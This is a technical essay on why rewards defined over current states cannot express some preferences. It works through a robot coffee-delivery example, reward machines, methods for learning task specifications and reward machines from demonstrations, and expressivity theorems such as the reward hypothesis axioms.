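Suppose the demonstrator starts in the hall, moves to the kitchen, returns to the hall, and then moves to the office. The kitchen and the office each lead only to the hall, so the robot chooses between them only on the first and third of its three moves, which gives four possible routes.

A maximum entropy learner with one indicator feature per room can represent any reward on rooms. It gives each route a probability proportional to exp(total reward). If x is exp(R(kitchen)) and y is exp(R(office)), the probability of the demonstrated route is

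xy/(x + y)²,

which is never more than 1/4. The demonstrator visits the kitchen and the office once each, and the learner matches these totals by giving the two rooms equal rewards. It then takes each of the four routes 25% of the time.

Discounting barely changes the result. If the learner matches discounted totals with γ = 0.9, the kitchen counts 0.9 and the office 0.729 in the demonstration. The learned reward is then 0.256 higher for the kitchen than for the office.

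| Route | Demonstrator | Learner, no discounting | Learner, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, hall, office | 100% | 25% | 25.3% |
| Kitchen, hall, kitchen | 0% | 25% | 30.5% |
| Office, hall, kitchen | 0% | 25% | 24.2% |
| Office, hall, office | 0% | 25% | 20.1% |

The discounted learner's most probable route visits the kitchen twice. A robot that maximised the learned reward would always take that route and never deliver the coffee.

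The hall causes the difficulty because the demonstrator turns towards the kitchen on the first visit and towards the office on the second. A policy without memory must use the same rule on both visits. If it always makes the same turn, it always fails. If it turns towards the kitchen with probability p, it completes the task in three moves with probability p(1 − p), which is again at most 1/4.

With more time, the robot would succeed more often, but it would also make extra trips to the kitchen. With no time limit, it has probability p of fetching coffee before its first visit to the office. At p = 0.9, it succeeds 90% of the time but makes an average of nine trips to the kitchen before it goes to the office.

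### Reward machines

A robot can solve this problem by keeping a short summary of the past and treating it as part of the present state. Recording the full history would be wasteful, because ten visits to three rooms could occur in up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences, most of which differ in ways that don't matter to the person.

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads events as they occur and gives rewards according to its current state. Its states record only the distinctions that affect the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) credit Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues with introducing reward machines, and trace the use of finite-state machines for history-dependent rewards to earlier work. Building a reward machine for "coffee, then office" takes four steps.

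The designer first chooses the events, which here are "kitchen", "hall" and "office". A labelling function L(s) gives the event that occurs in each state of the environment. In a larger house, every cell of the kitchen floor could have the label "kitchen".

The designer then defines the machine. It has a set of states U, an initial state, a function δᵤ(u, l) that gives the next machine state after event l, and a function δᵣ(u, l) that gives the reward for that event. Our machine has four states:

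| Machine state | After "kitchen" | After "hall" | After "office" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Coffee, reward 0 | Start, reward 0 | Failed, reward 0 |
| Coffee | Coffee, reward 0 | Coffee, reward 0 | Done, reward 1 |
| Done | Done, reward 0 | Done, reward 0 | Done, reward 0 |
| Failed | Failed, reward 0 | Failed, reward 0 | Failed, reward 0 |

The events kitchen, hall, office take the machine from Start to Coffee, leave it there, and then take it to Done, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The events office, hall, kitchen take it to Failed, and the rewards are all 0.

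The next step combines the machine with the environment. A state of the combined process, called the product, is a pair (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. With three rooms and four machine states there are 12 pairs, of which the robot can reach nine. An action moves the robot with the same probabilities as before, and the machine then reads the event in the new room:

P((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

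The reward for this step is δᵣ(u, L(s′)). It depends only on the current pair and the next room, so it is Markov over the product even though it is not Markov over the rooms. Papers such as *RM-VLM* (2026) and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) use the same construction. Its main benefit is that standard reinforcement learning and IRL methods work on the product without modification.

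The reward is linear in indicators of the combined state. In the three-move task, the robot enters "in the office, Done" exactly when it succeeds, and it can do so only once, so a weight of 1 on that indicator and 0 on the others gives the right reward. If a maximum entropy learner gives the indicator a weight of w, it takes the demonstrated route with probability exp(w)/(exp(w) + 3), which is 98.0% when w is 5. Without discounting, no reward on rooms could raise that probability above 25%. If a task lets the robot stay in a finished state, the designer can instead use one indicator for each pair of a machine state u and next event l, with weight δᵣ(u, l). Our machine would then need 12 weights.

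Recording the past does not help a linear learner if the record is only a separate feature. For example, a person may value being in the office only after visiting the kitchen. This preference is conjunctive, so the learner needs the product of the features "has visited the kitchen" and "is in the office". The reward machine represents this conjunction because it reaches Done only when both conditions hold in the right order.

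Reward machines can also give different rewards for different histories. Corazza and colleagues use a mining task in which an agent must find equipment, then ore, and then go to a market. The machine moves to one state after the agent finds gold and another after it finds platinum, because the reward at the market is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. The agent gets no reward for going to the market if it hasn't first picked up equipment, and stepping into a trap ends the episode with no reward. A reward machine can represent "always move in the same direction" in a similar way, by using its states to record the first direction.

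Reward machines still cannot express some preferences. A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot count without limit and cannot check that the robot has made exactly as many deliveries as people requested, however many that is. It also scores only what happens, so it cannot represent the owner's preference for a coin toss.

### Choosing what to record

A simpler record of the past than a reward machine has one bit for each region, which changes from 0 to 1 on the first visit and then stays at 1. This is enough for "coffee, then office", because the kitchen bit shows whether the robot has already been to the kitchen when it first enters the office. But a bit that is already 1 cannot record another visit. Suppose a robot must take coffee to the office and then take a second coffee to the study. After the first delivery, the kitchen and office bits are both 1, and they are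 still 1 after the robot collects the second coffee. When the robot is in the hall, its room and the bits are therefore the same whether it should go to the kitchen for the second coffee or to the study to deliver it. A reward machine can distinguish these cases by using a separate state for each stage.

Bits also have the disadvantage of producing many combinations. One bit for each of ten regions gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, whereas a machine for visiting the same regions in a fixed order needs 11 states to record progress, plus one for failure.

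A learner can also work out what to record. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that learns an automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts the sequences of subgoals that complete the task. The method then infers a reward that depends on the states of both the automaton and the environment. According to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024), the same work showed that IRL without memory does poorly when the true reward depends on history, and often earns no reward.

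Memarian and colleagues' learner had more information than an ordinary IRL method, though. It used Dana Angluin's 1987 L\* algorithm, which learns an automaton by querying a teacher. The teacher told the learner which sequences of subgoals completed the task, so the method doesn't show that a learner can work out from demonstrations alone which past events to record.

### A rule learned from five demonstrations

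Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, had already tried to infer a rule about the past without a teacher. In their example, a robot moves over a grid of coloured tiles and must recharge at a yellow tile while avoiding red tiles, which are lava. If it steps on a blue tile, which is water, it must dry off on a brown tile before recharging. The robot can sense the colour of its current tile, but this doesn't show whether the robot is wet.

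Their method looks for a specification, which is a rule that each path either satisfies or breaks. To score a rule, it compares two numbers. One is q, the share of the demonstrations that satisfy the rule. The other is p, the probability that a robot taking random actions would satisfy it. With n demonstrations, the score of a rule with q at least as large as p is approximately

exp(n·[q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]).

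The expression in square brackets measures how far the demonstrations are from random behaviour. If all five demonstrations satisfy a rule that random actions satisfy half the time, the score is 2⁵ = 32. If random actions satisfy the rule only a tenth of the time, the score is 10⁵ = 100,000. A rule that every path satisfies scores 1, regardless of the number of demonstrations. The method also tolerates mistakes. If random actions satisfy a rule a tenth of the time and only four of the five demonstrations satisfy it, the rule still scores about 900.

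The researchers assumed that the robot already knew to recharge and avoid lava, and gave it five demonstrations from which to learn the rule about water. A small grammar of logical and temporal expressions generated 930 candidate rules. When one rule implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter rule always scores at least as high, so the algorithm had to calculate p for only 172 candidates. The search took about 95 seconds and found the intended rule: whenever the robot gets wet, it must not recharge until it has dried off.

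This is a good result from five demonstrations, but it relied heavily on the grammar, which contained the right rule and used colours that the researchers had chosen because they mattered. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for a fixed list of candidates. Its method alternates between guessing which paths the task should accept or reject to make the demonstrations more likely, and sampling tasks that agree with those guesses. For tasks in the form of finite-state machines, it identified the task from one or two expert demonstrations.

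The 2017 paper also argues that rules are easier to combine than rewards. Let f be 1 if a path satisfies the lava rule and 0 otherwise, and define g the same way for the water rule. A person who wants the robot to follow both rules has a conjunctive preference over whole paths, represented by the smaller of f and g. Adding the scores instead gives partial credit to a path that follows only one rule. The resulting behaviour can vary greatly with the relative scale of the two rewards and the discount factor.

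To illustrate this sensitivity, the researchers trained a maximum entropy learner with linear features on a map without water or drying tiles, where the robot only had to recharge and avoid lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, the best policy for the learned reward avoided the lava. After they removed one recharging tile, the best policy for the same reward went through the lava to reach another. They acknowledge that a different discount factor would avoid this. A larger penalty on lava could also keep the robot out of it. The example therefore shows that learned weights may not transfer to a slightly different map, but it doesn't show that every linear reward would fail.

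A path can only pass or fail a specification, so specifications cannot directly express "run as fast as possible". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest specifying "win the race" instead, with a risk of losing at every step, so that trying to satisfy the specification also means running fast.

### Learning a reward machine from behaviour

Topper and colleagues infer a reward machine, which can assign more than two levels of reward. Earlier methods for learning reward machines usually required the learner to see the rewards, as Corazza and colleagues' method does. Topper and colleagues' learner sees only the expert's states, actions and past events.

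The learner can run the past events through any candidate machine to find the expert's machine state at each step. It then computes Q, the best long-term reward available after each action in the product. The expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(αQ), where a larger α means fewer mistakes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the demonstrations under that machine.

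There are too many possible machines to try them all. A machine with n states, m events and G possible reward values has nm entries for the next state and nm for the reward, so there are (nG)ⁿᵐ possible machines. Even our coffee machine, with four states, three events and two reward values, is one of about 69 billion. Many of these differ only in the names of their states, but the number of distinct machines is still very large.

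Topper and colleagues search by simulated annealing. The search starts with a random machine and repeatedly proposes a new one in which some entries have changed. It accepts the new machine with probability

min(1, (likelihood ratio)^(1/T) × prior ratio),

where both ratios compare the new machine with the current one. The temperature T is high at first, so the search often accepts worse machines and can escape from poor solutions. T then falls, as does the number of entries that change at each step. The prior favours simple machines, giving each entry a probability of 3/4 of paying no reward and 3/5 of leaving the machine in the same state. The researchers ran the search three times for each task and kept the highest-scoring machine.

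They tested the method on three gridworlds. The first is the recharging task from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. In another, the expert takes coffee to an office while avoiding decorations. The last adds a choice of coffee machines, one of which makes weak coffee with a reward of 1 and the other strong coffee with a reward of 2. After learning, the robot followed the best policy for the inferred machine over 100 episodes and the researchers averaged the true rewards it earned:

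| Task | Machine states | Demonstration episodes | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 3 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Weak or strong coffee | 4 | 300 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner did better than the expert on both coffee tasks because the expert made deliberate random errors and the learner did not. On the last task, the learner received the reward of 2.0 for strong coffee. A method that could only represent success and failure could not rank strong coffee above weak coffee while still giving weak coffee some value.

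These results depend on a lot of prior information. The learner knew the number of machine states, the possible reward values and the event in each cell. The number of states matters most, because choosing it means deciding in advance how much memory the preference needs. The researchers suggest that future work learn this number from the data. The learner also had many demonstrations for such small tasks. The researchers scored each learner in the same gridworld where the expert had acted, so the experiment doesn't test transfer.

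Topper and colleagues did not compare their method's performance with the 2017 method's because the 2017 method was too slow. It requires checking which candidates imply which others, which is practical for 930 rules, but millions of reward machines form trillions of pairs. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) points out that Topper and colleagues' method also has no guarantee that the expert's behaviour identifies the right machine.

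### What behaviour can identify

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, provide a guarantee of this kind. They assume that the learner knows the events and how the demonstrator would act in each state after every possible sequence of events up to some length. The demonstrator follows a maximum entropy policy, so every action has a nonzero probability.

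If the demonstrator acts differently in the same room after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. In the coffee example, the demonstrator in the hall usually turns towards the kitchen at the start and towards the office after visiting the kitchen, which a machine with one state cannot explain. Each such pair of histories is a constraint on the machine. A satisfiability solver, a program that searches for yes-or-no values that meet a list of logical conditions, looks for a machine that meets all these constraints. The search tries machines with one state first, then two, and so on, so the learner needs only an upper limit on the number of states.

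Once it has the machine's transitions, the method fits the rewards with ordinary IRL on the product. The features ensure that the reward depends only on the machine state and the next event. The method therefore still uses a linear reward, but only after the solver has determined what the machine needs to remember.

The learner can recover a machine only up to policy equivalence. Two machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if their optimal policies act the same way after every history. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S|·u² are enough to find a policy-equivalent machine, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the maximum number of machine states.

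To see why, suppose a learned machine explains all the histories up to that length but fails on a longer pair, putting both histories in the same state even though the demonstrator acts differently after them. If the true machine and the learned machine run side by side, there are at most |S|·u² combinations of an environment state and two machine states, so a longer history must reach some combination twice. Cutting out the part between the two visits shortens the history without changing where it ends. Repeating this gives two short histories on which the learned machine also fails, which contradicts the assumption that it explains all the short ones.

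In practice, much shorter histories can be enough. One test uses a 4 by 4 grid with four rooms, A to D, which the demonstrator patrols in order. With 16 cells and four machine states, the bound is 256 steps, but histories of six steps identified the machine exactly, apart from the names of its states. The solver took about 7 seconds to satisfy 168,341 constraints. Adding the assumption that staying in a room never advances the task reduced this to 7,264 constraints and less than a second.

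The layout affects how much history the learner needs. With a hallway between the rooms, the demonstrator had to pass through it between subtasks, and the researchers used nine-step histories to recover the same machine.

In another test, the recovered machine was ambiguous. A robot had to stack blocks in arrangement a and then arrangement b without passing through arrangement d. Success earned a reward of 1 at every later step. Passing through d earned 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affected its reward, so the demonstrator acted at random and its later behaviour gives no evidence about whether the robot succeeded. The solver found more than 1,000 machines with up to four states that fitted the behaviour, and a three-state machine also fitted it.

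Policy-equivalent reward machines are interchangeable as long as the robot stays in the same environment. They may not be equivalent in another house, where the robot might reach situations that the first house's layout ruled out. So a designer who wants to transfer a learned reward machine needs evidence from environments that distinguish the remaining candidates.

### Learning the events as well

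All of these methods need someone to define the events. This can be difficult when the robot's input is a camera image, since a program must recognise that the robot is in a kitchen before the reward machine can react to it. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) handles the case where the designer knows the task's logic but not how to detect its events. In the paper's example, an agent must visit a pickaxe, a door and some lava in any order, and it sees only an image of the grid. The current image shows whether the agent is on an item, but not which items it has already visited. A neural network learns from the agent's rewards to assign event probabilities to each image, and a probabilistic version of the reward machine tracks progress.

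In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner does not observe rewards. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, extend their earlier method to learn both the events and the reward machine from the demonstrator's behaviour. The solver now also chooses a label for each grid cell. Histories of length |S|·u² are again enough.

They tested this on the four-room patrol and on a warehouse task, where a robot repeatedly collects an item and drops it off while avoiding a danger zone. With histories of nine steps, the solver correctly grouped cells that had the same effect on the task and recovered both machines, apart from names such as "pickup" for a group of cells.

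The computing resources needed to use every history grow very quickly. On the patrol task, nine steps gave about 382,000 histories and 414 million pairs of histories in which the demonstrator acted differently after one than after the other. Storing the pairs took 24.76 GB, and the researchers used only a random sample of them as constraints.

To reduce this burden, the learner can choose which histories to ask about. It first solves the problem with short histories, which leaves many candidate machines. It then looks for two longer histories that lead to the same state in about half of the candidates and to different states in the other half. If the demonstrator acts differently after the two histories, the learner can discard the candidates in which they lead to the same state.

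On the patrol task, this method started with 1,152 candidates and converged on the correct machine in 96.6% of 30 trials by a depth of 13 steps. Choosing histories at random left an average of 378 candidates at the same depth. The method also cut the memory for the pairs to 0.147 GB and roughly halved the total running time, from about 7,200 to 3,500 seconds, which is still long for a grid with 16 cells.

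Shehab and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a robot may need memory. The task may have stages, as in "coffee, then office", or the robot's sensors may miss part of the present situation. For example, a demonstrator who hears the owner come home may behave differently for the rest of the evening, even though the sound has stopped. A learner could represent this with an extra machine state, but that state would record a belief about where the owner is rather than progress through a task, and the belief would be wrong if the owner later left without the robot noticing. Shehab and colleagues designed their method for tasks with stages and leave combining the two kinds of memory to future work.

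The guarantees also assume that the learner has the demonstrator's action probabilities after each relevant history, but real demonstrations provide only samples. A careful person who wants coffee before the office may never go to the office first. Their demonstrations then don't show whether the robot should start again after that mistake, continue to the kitchen anyway, or stop. The designer could ask the person directly, or start from a description of the task, as *RM-VLM* does when it builds reward machines from ordinary language.

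## Which preferences escape every reward on states?

If each state or state-action pair has its own indicator feature, a linear reward can represent any reward function over them. Some preferences still cannot be expressed by any such reward, as in the earlier example about the order of two subtasks.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study these limits in general. They fix a finite environment, a discount factor and a start state, and consider deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. A person can describe a task to the robot in one of three forms:

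- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least the subgoal within twenty"

A task can be a person's ranking of policies or of trajectories. A reward expresses the task if the returns from the start state give the same ranking. Abel and colleagues prove that both kinds include tasks that no Markov reward can express.

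### Two plants and two kinds of water

Suppose a robot alternates between watering a plant in the kitchen and a plant in the office, starting in the kitchen. Each time it uses either tap or filtered water. The owner wants to know whether filtered water helps, so one plant should always get tap water and the other filtered, but it doesn't matter which. If TF means tap water in the kitchen and filtered water in the office, TF and FT are acceptable policies, and TT and FF are not.

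A policy that uses water a in the kitchen and water b in the office has a return of

V(ab) = [R(kitchen, a) + γR(office, b)]/(1 − γ²).

The values satisfy V(TF) + V(FT) = V(TT) + V(FF), because each side contains each of the four rewards once. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher values than the unacceptable ones. This is the "exactly one" preference again, but over actions in two states instead of over two features of one state.

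The result holds for any environment with two states and two actions, whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor, even if the actions affect where the robot goes next. Suppose some reward makes TF and FT both better than TT and FF. If TF were not optimal in every state, then by the policy improvement theorem, changing its action in one state would give a policy at least as good from every starting point. But changing one action turns TF into TT or FF, which are worse. TF must therefore be optimal in every state, and so must FT. Both kinds of water are then optimal in both the kitchen and the office, so TT and FF are optimal too, which contradicts the assumption.

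### Equally good or good enough

Abel and colleagues distinguish two standards for whether a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies. The stricter one requires all the acceptable policies to be optimal, and therefore equally good. The weaker one only requires each of them to be better than every unacceptable policy.

Suppose the owner isn't running an experiment but has only enough filtered water for one plant, so FF is the only unacceptable policy. If TT and TF are equally good, the two kinds of water must earn the same reward in the office. If TT and FT are equally good, they must earn the same reward in the kitchen. If both hold, FF is as good as the other three policies, so no reward meets the stricter standard.

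A reward of 1 for tap water and 0 for filtered water meets the weaker standard. With γ = 0.9, TT earns 10, TF earns 5.26, FT earns 4.74 and FF earns 0. But a robot that maximises this reward never uses filtered water, although the owner is happy for one plant to get it. The weaker standard is more useful when the robot may settle on a policy that is good but not optimal, because every acceptable policy earns more than FF.

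### A linear program over visits

Let ρ(s, a) be the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's return is the sum of R(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is a sum of these visit counts weighted by the rewards. The earlier linear program for comparisons therefore also works here, with visit counts in place of features.

A set of acceptable policies implies many comparisons. With 20 states and four actions, there are more than a trillion deterministic policies. Abel and colleagues compare the acceptable policies only with their "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. In this example, each acceptable policy has at most 60 such neighbours.

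If the acceptable policies beat the fringe, they beat every unacceptable policy, because of policy improvement. Improving an acceptable policy step by step can then never lead out of the acceptable set, so the set contains an optimal policy. Improving an unacceptable policy in the same way eventually leads into the set. The last policy before it enters is in the fringe and is at least as good as the starting policy, so the acceptable policies beat the starting policy too.

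As before, the program maximises the margin in these comparisons, and some reward expresses the task if and only if the largest margin is positive. It runs in polynomial time, but only if rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that, for orderings of policies, the problem is NP-hard when every reward must be 0 or 1.

We can test a list of features by replacing R(s) with w·φ(s). Each policy's return becomes w·μ(π), and the program solves for one weight per feature instead of one reward per state. If the full program finds a reward but the restricted one does not, the features are inadequate. If neither does, no other features of the current state would help.

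The answer can depend on how much of the preference the task includes. Consider again the robot that starts at the desk and needs four steps to return with coffee, with γ = 0.5. These are the feature expectations of four policies:

| Policy | Has coffee | At desk | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee and return to the desk | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| Stay at the desk | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fetch coffee and stay in the kitchen | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
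| Go to the hall and stay there | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the task is only to make the first policy optimal, weights of 2 for coffee and 1 for the desk are enough. The first policy then earns 2.125 and staying at the desk earns 2. But if the task includes the person's indifference between the last two policies, the weight on coffee must be zero. Fetching coffee then beats staying at the desk only if the desk's weight is negative, and beats staying in the kitchen only if the desk's weight is positive. These conditions conflict, so the restricted program fails, although a reward of 1 for coffee at the desk expresses the whole ordering.

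### Random tasks

Abel and colleagues used their program to estimate how many sets of acceptable policies a Markov reward can express. For each data point, they sampled 200 random sets. The environments usually had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95. The researchers varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed.

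In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. The share of expressible tasks fell as the number of acceptable policies grew and as those policies became more different from each other. The researchers call the second trend perhaps the most striking, and they warn that both trends may not hold in other environments.

The contradiction in the proof for two states also arises whenever two policies differ in more than one state, so no reward can make both better than all the others. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies, and each differs from only 8 of the other 80 in a single state. If the robot can reach every state, rewards can therefore express only 10% of random pairs.

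The researchers also found that more tasks were expressible under the weaker standard. This makes sense for larger sets of policies, as in the example with limited filtered water. But the two standards are equivalent for sets of two policies, the default size given in the paper's appendix, so any gap at that size would have to come from the sampling or the implementation.

In another experiment, the program computed a reward for a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the robot's moves often slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm quickly learned one of them from this reward, whereas the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. This shows that the program's rewards are usable, but the designer had to know two complete policies in advance.

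### A list of permitted actions

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give an exact condition for the stricter standard, allowing policies that choose actions at random. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if one can list permitted actions for each state so that the set contains exactly the policies that use only those actions.

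Such a list is sufficient because a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly the policies that follow the list optimal. It is necessary because all optimal policies give each action in a state the same long-term value, so an action that is optimal in one state remains optimal whichever optimal actions the policy takes in other states.

In the plant example, 9 of the 15 non-empty sets of deterministic policies have this form. The exceptions are the four sets of three policies and the pairs {TF, FT} and {TT, FF}. Under the weaker standard, the four sets of three also qualify, but the two pairs still do not. With four states and three actions, only 2,401 of about 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets have this form. As with random sortings of features, this proportion is weak evidence about real preferences.

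However, no reward on states can express some natural tasks. Both papers give the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. If a reward makes all four optimal, every direction must be optimal in every cell, so a policy that zigzags is optimal too.

### Remembering the first move

A reward machine can express this task by recording the robot's first move. The robot may start in any of the four directions, but afterwards it may move only in the recorded direction. A reward of −1 for any other move makes the acceptable behaviour optimal. On a 10 by 10 grid, recording the first move increases the number of states from 100 to at most 500. Recording the first kind of water solves the plant problem in the same way.

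Adding a record of the past to the state does not let a reward express a task that requires random behaviour. Skalse and Abate's example is to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If a reward makes this policy optimal, each of the three actions must be optimal, so always playing rock is optimal too. The same argument applies in every state that the record adds.

The owner who wants a coin toss to decide who gets the coffee has the same problem. Alternating, which the robot could do by remembering whom it served last, is a different policy. But if the robot has a real coin, the result of the toss can be part of the state. A reward can then require the robot to serve the owner on heads and the guest on tails, which is a deterministic policy because the randomness comes from the coin.

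Another solution is to change the objective. A maximum entropy objective adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so a robot with equal rewards for rock, paper and scissors plays each a third of the time.

### Several objectives and risk

Skalse and Abate also study tasks that combine several rewards. Suppose one reward counts the owner's coffees and another counts the guest's, and the owner wants to maximise the smaller of the two expected totals. If the robot serves one coffee per step and γ = 0.9, always serving the owner gives totals of 10 and 0, and always serving the guest gives 0 and 10. Tossing a coin at each step to decide whom to serve gives expected totals of 5 and 5, so it is the best of the three policies.

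Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as a combined objective, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. As before, no weighted sum can put the coin toss above both of the other policies, so no Markov reward can match an objective that does, even if the designer is free to choose the reward for every state and action. The theorem also rules out a matching Markov reward for most objectives that require one total to reach a threshold before another counts.

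Markov rewards cannot always express risk aversion either. A person might prefer a guaranteed total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has a higher average. Economists usually represent this by applying a concave function to the total reward, or return. Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward reproduces such a transformation for every possible trajectory, unless the function only multiplies the return by a positive constant and adds another constant.

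Memory does help with risk. If the state records the total so far, the robot's reward at each step can be the increase in the concave function of that total. In an undiscounted task, these increases add up to the transformed total.

Other tasks depend on what the robot could do. For example, it may be required to always be able to return to its starting point. In a known house, the designer can penalise every state from which return is impossible. Skalse and Abate show that no ordinary reward expresses such a task in all environments, because the robot may be able to return from a staircase in one house but not in another.

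### Which axioms are enough?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify the conditions under which this is true. They start with preferences between lotteries over histories, which are finite sequences of events, and require five axioms. The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility:

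- Completeness: the person prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

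These axioms give every history h a utility u(h). A robot could receive the increase in utility after each event, but the size of the increase might depend on everything that had happened before. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, prevents this. It requires that putting an event t before two histories A and B multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)).

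Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t) for each event t such that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). The discount factor can vary between events, whereas Abel and colleagues keep it fixed. Bowling and colleagues also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

The preference for coffee before the office breaks the fifth axiom. Let t be a visit to the kitchen, A a visit to the office and B a wait in the hall. The office is worth 1 more than the hall after a visit to the kitchen, but the two are worth the same without one. The axiom requires the first difference to equal γ(t) times the second, which is impossible because 1 cannot equal γ(t) × 0.

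A reward on states also cannot express the preferences in the plant experiment. In the office, the owner prefers filtered water if the plant got tap water in the kitchen, and tap water if it got filtered water there. Under such a reward, an earlier event cannot reverse a preference between later ones, because the discount γ(t) is never negative.

Bowling and colleagues reply to Abel and colleagues' counterexamples on this basis. In one counterexample, a policy is unacceptable only because of what it would do in a state the robot never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on the histories those policies produce. For the two-state example, they cite later work by Abel and colleagues that removes the problem by adding information to the state. The designer can then base rewards on this larger state, which may include the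 state of a reward machine. Bowling and colleagues expect a modified fifth axiom would cover these preferences.

This reply doesn't extend to the coin-toss preference, which violates independence. If the owner is indifferent between serving one person and serving the other, independence requires a coin toss between them to be exactly as good as serving either one. Recording more of the past can't change this if the owner is still indifferent between the two outcomes.

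### Safety before everything else

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop the continuity axiom in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. They consider a person for whom one outcome is so bad that even a tiny chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. No mixture of a good outcome and the disaster is then exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome, which violates continuity.

These preferences need a reward with two components. The robot first compares policies by safety and uses the ordinary return only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if such preferences satisfy the other three classical axioms and do not depend on past events, the robot can still add up rewards step by step, with vectors as rewards and matrices in place of discount factors.

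A single reward with a large penalty can often produce the same behaviour. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between them. If that difference is 0.001 and the ordinary returns never differ by more than 10, any penalty above 10,000 ranks these policies correctly. But the same penalty may be too small in another environment, and no penalty works for all randomised policies, because their risks can be arbitrarily close.

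In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) list several ways to specify goals that are more expressive than a Markov reward, including lexicographic, constrained and risk-sensitive objectives and temporal logic. They also compare how easy these are to compute with. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which finds good policies by working backwards from later states to earlier ones. Abel and Ho consider it an open question which axioms goals should satisfy.

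## How much does the policy lose, and how would the misfit show?

A reward that cannot express a person's preference may still lead a robot to do exactly what they want, or it may lead to the worst behaviour available. Which happens depends on how much of the true reward the features fail to capture and on which options the robot has.

### Equal totals, unequal returns

As Abbeel and Ng showed, if the true reward is w·φ, a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations to within ε also matches the expert's return to within ε. Now suppose the true reward is w·φ(s) + e(s), where e is the part that the weighted sum leaves out. The expert's return minus the learner's is then

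w·(μ(expert) − μ(learner)) + E[Σₜ γᵗ e(sₜ) | expert] − E[Σₜ γᵗ e(sₜ) | learner].

Matching makes the first term small but does not affect the other two. If e is at most m in every state, each of those two is at most m/(1 − γ) in size, so the loss is at most ε + 2m/(1 − γ).

This bound can be too loose to be useful. For coffee at the desk, the closest weighted sum is off by one third, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is 6.67 plus ε. The robot that needs four steps to bring coffee back to the desk can earn at most 6.56 in total, so the bound would hold even if the robot earned nothing.

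Haug and colleagues' teaching risk describes the same problem in terms of directions. Suppose the true reward is linear in a full list of features, with a weight vector w\* of length one, and a matrix A turns the full features into the learner's features. Split w\* into u + v, where u lies in the directions that A sends to zero and v is perpendicular to them. If the learner matches the expert exactly on its own features, the difference d between their full feature expectations also lies in the directions that A sends to zero. Then v·d = 0, and the gap between their returns is

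|w\*·d| = |u·d| ≤ ‖u‖·‖d‖.

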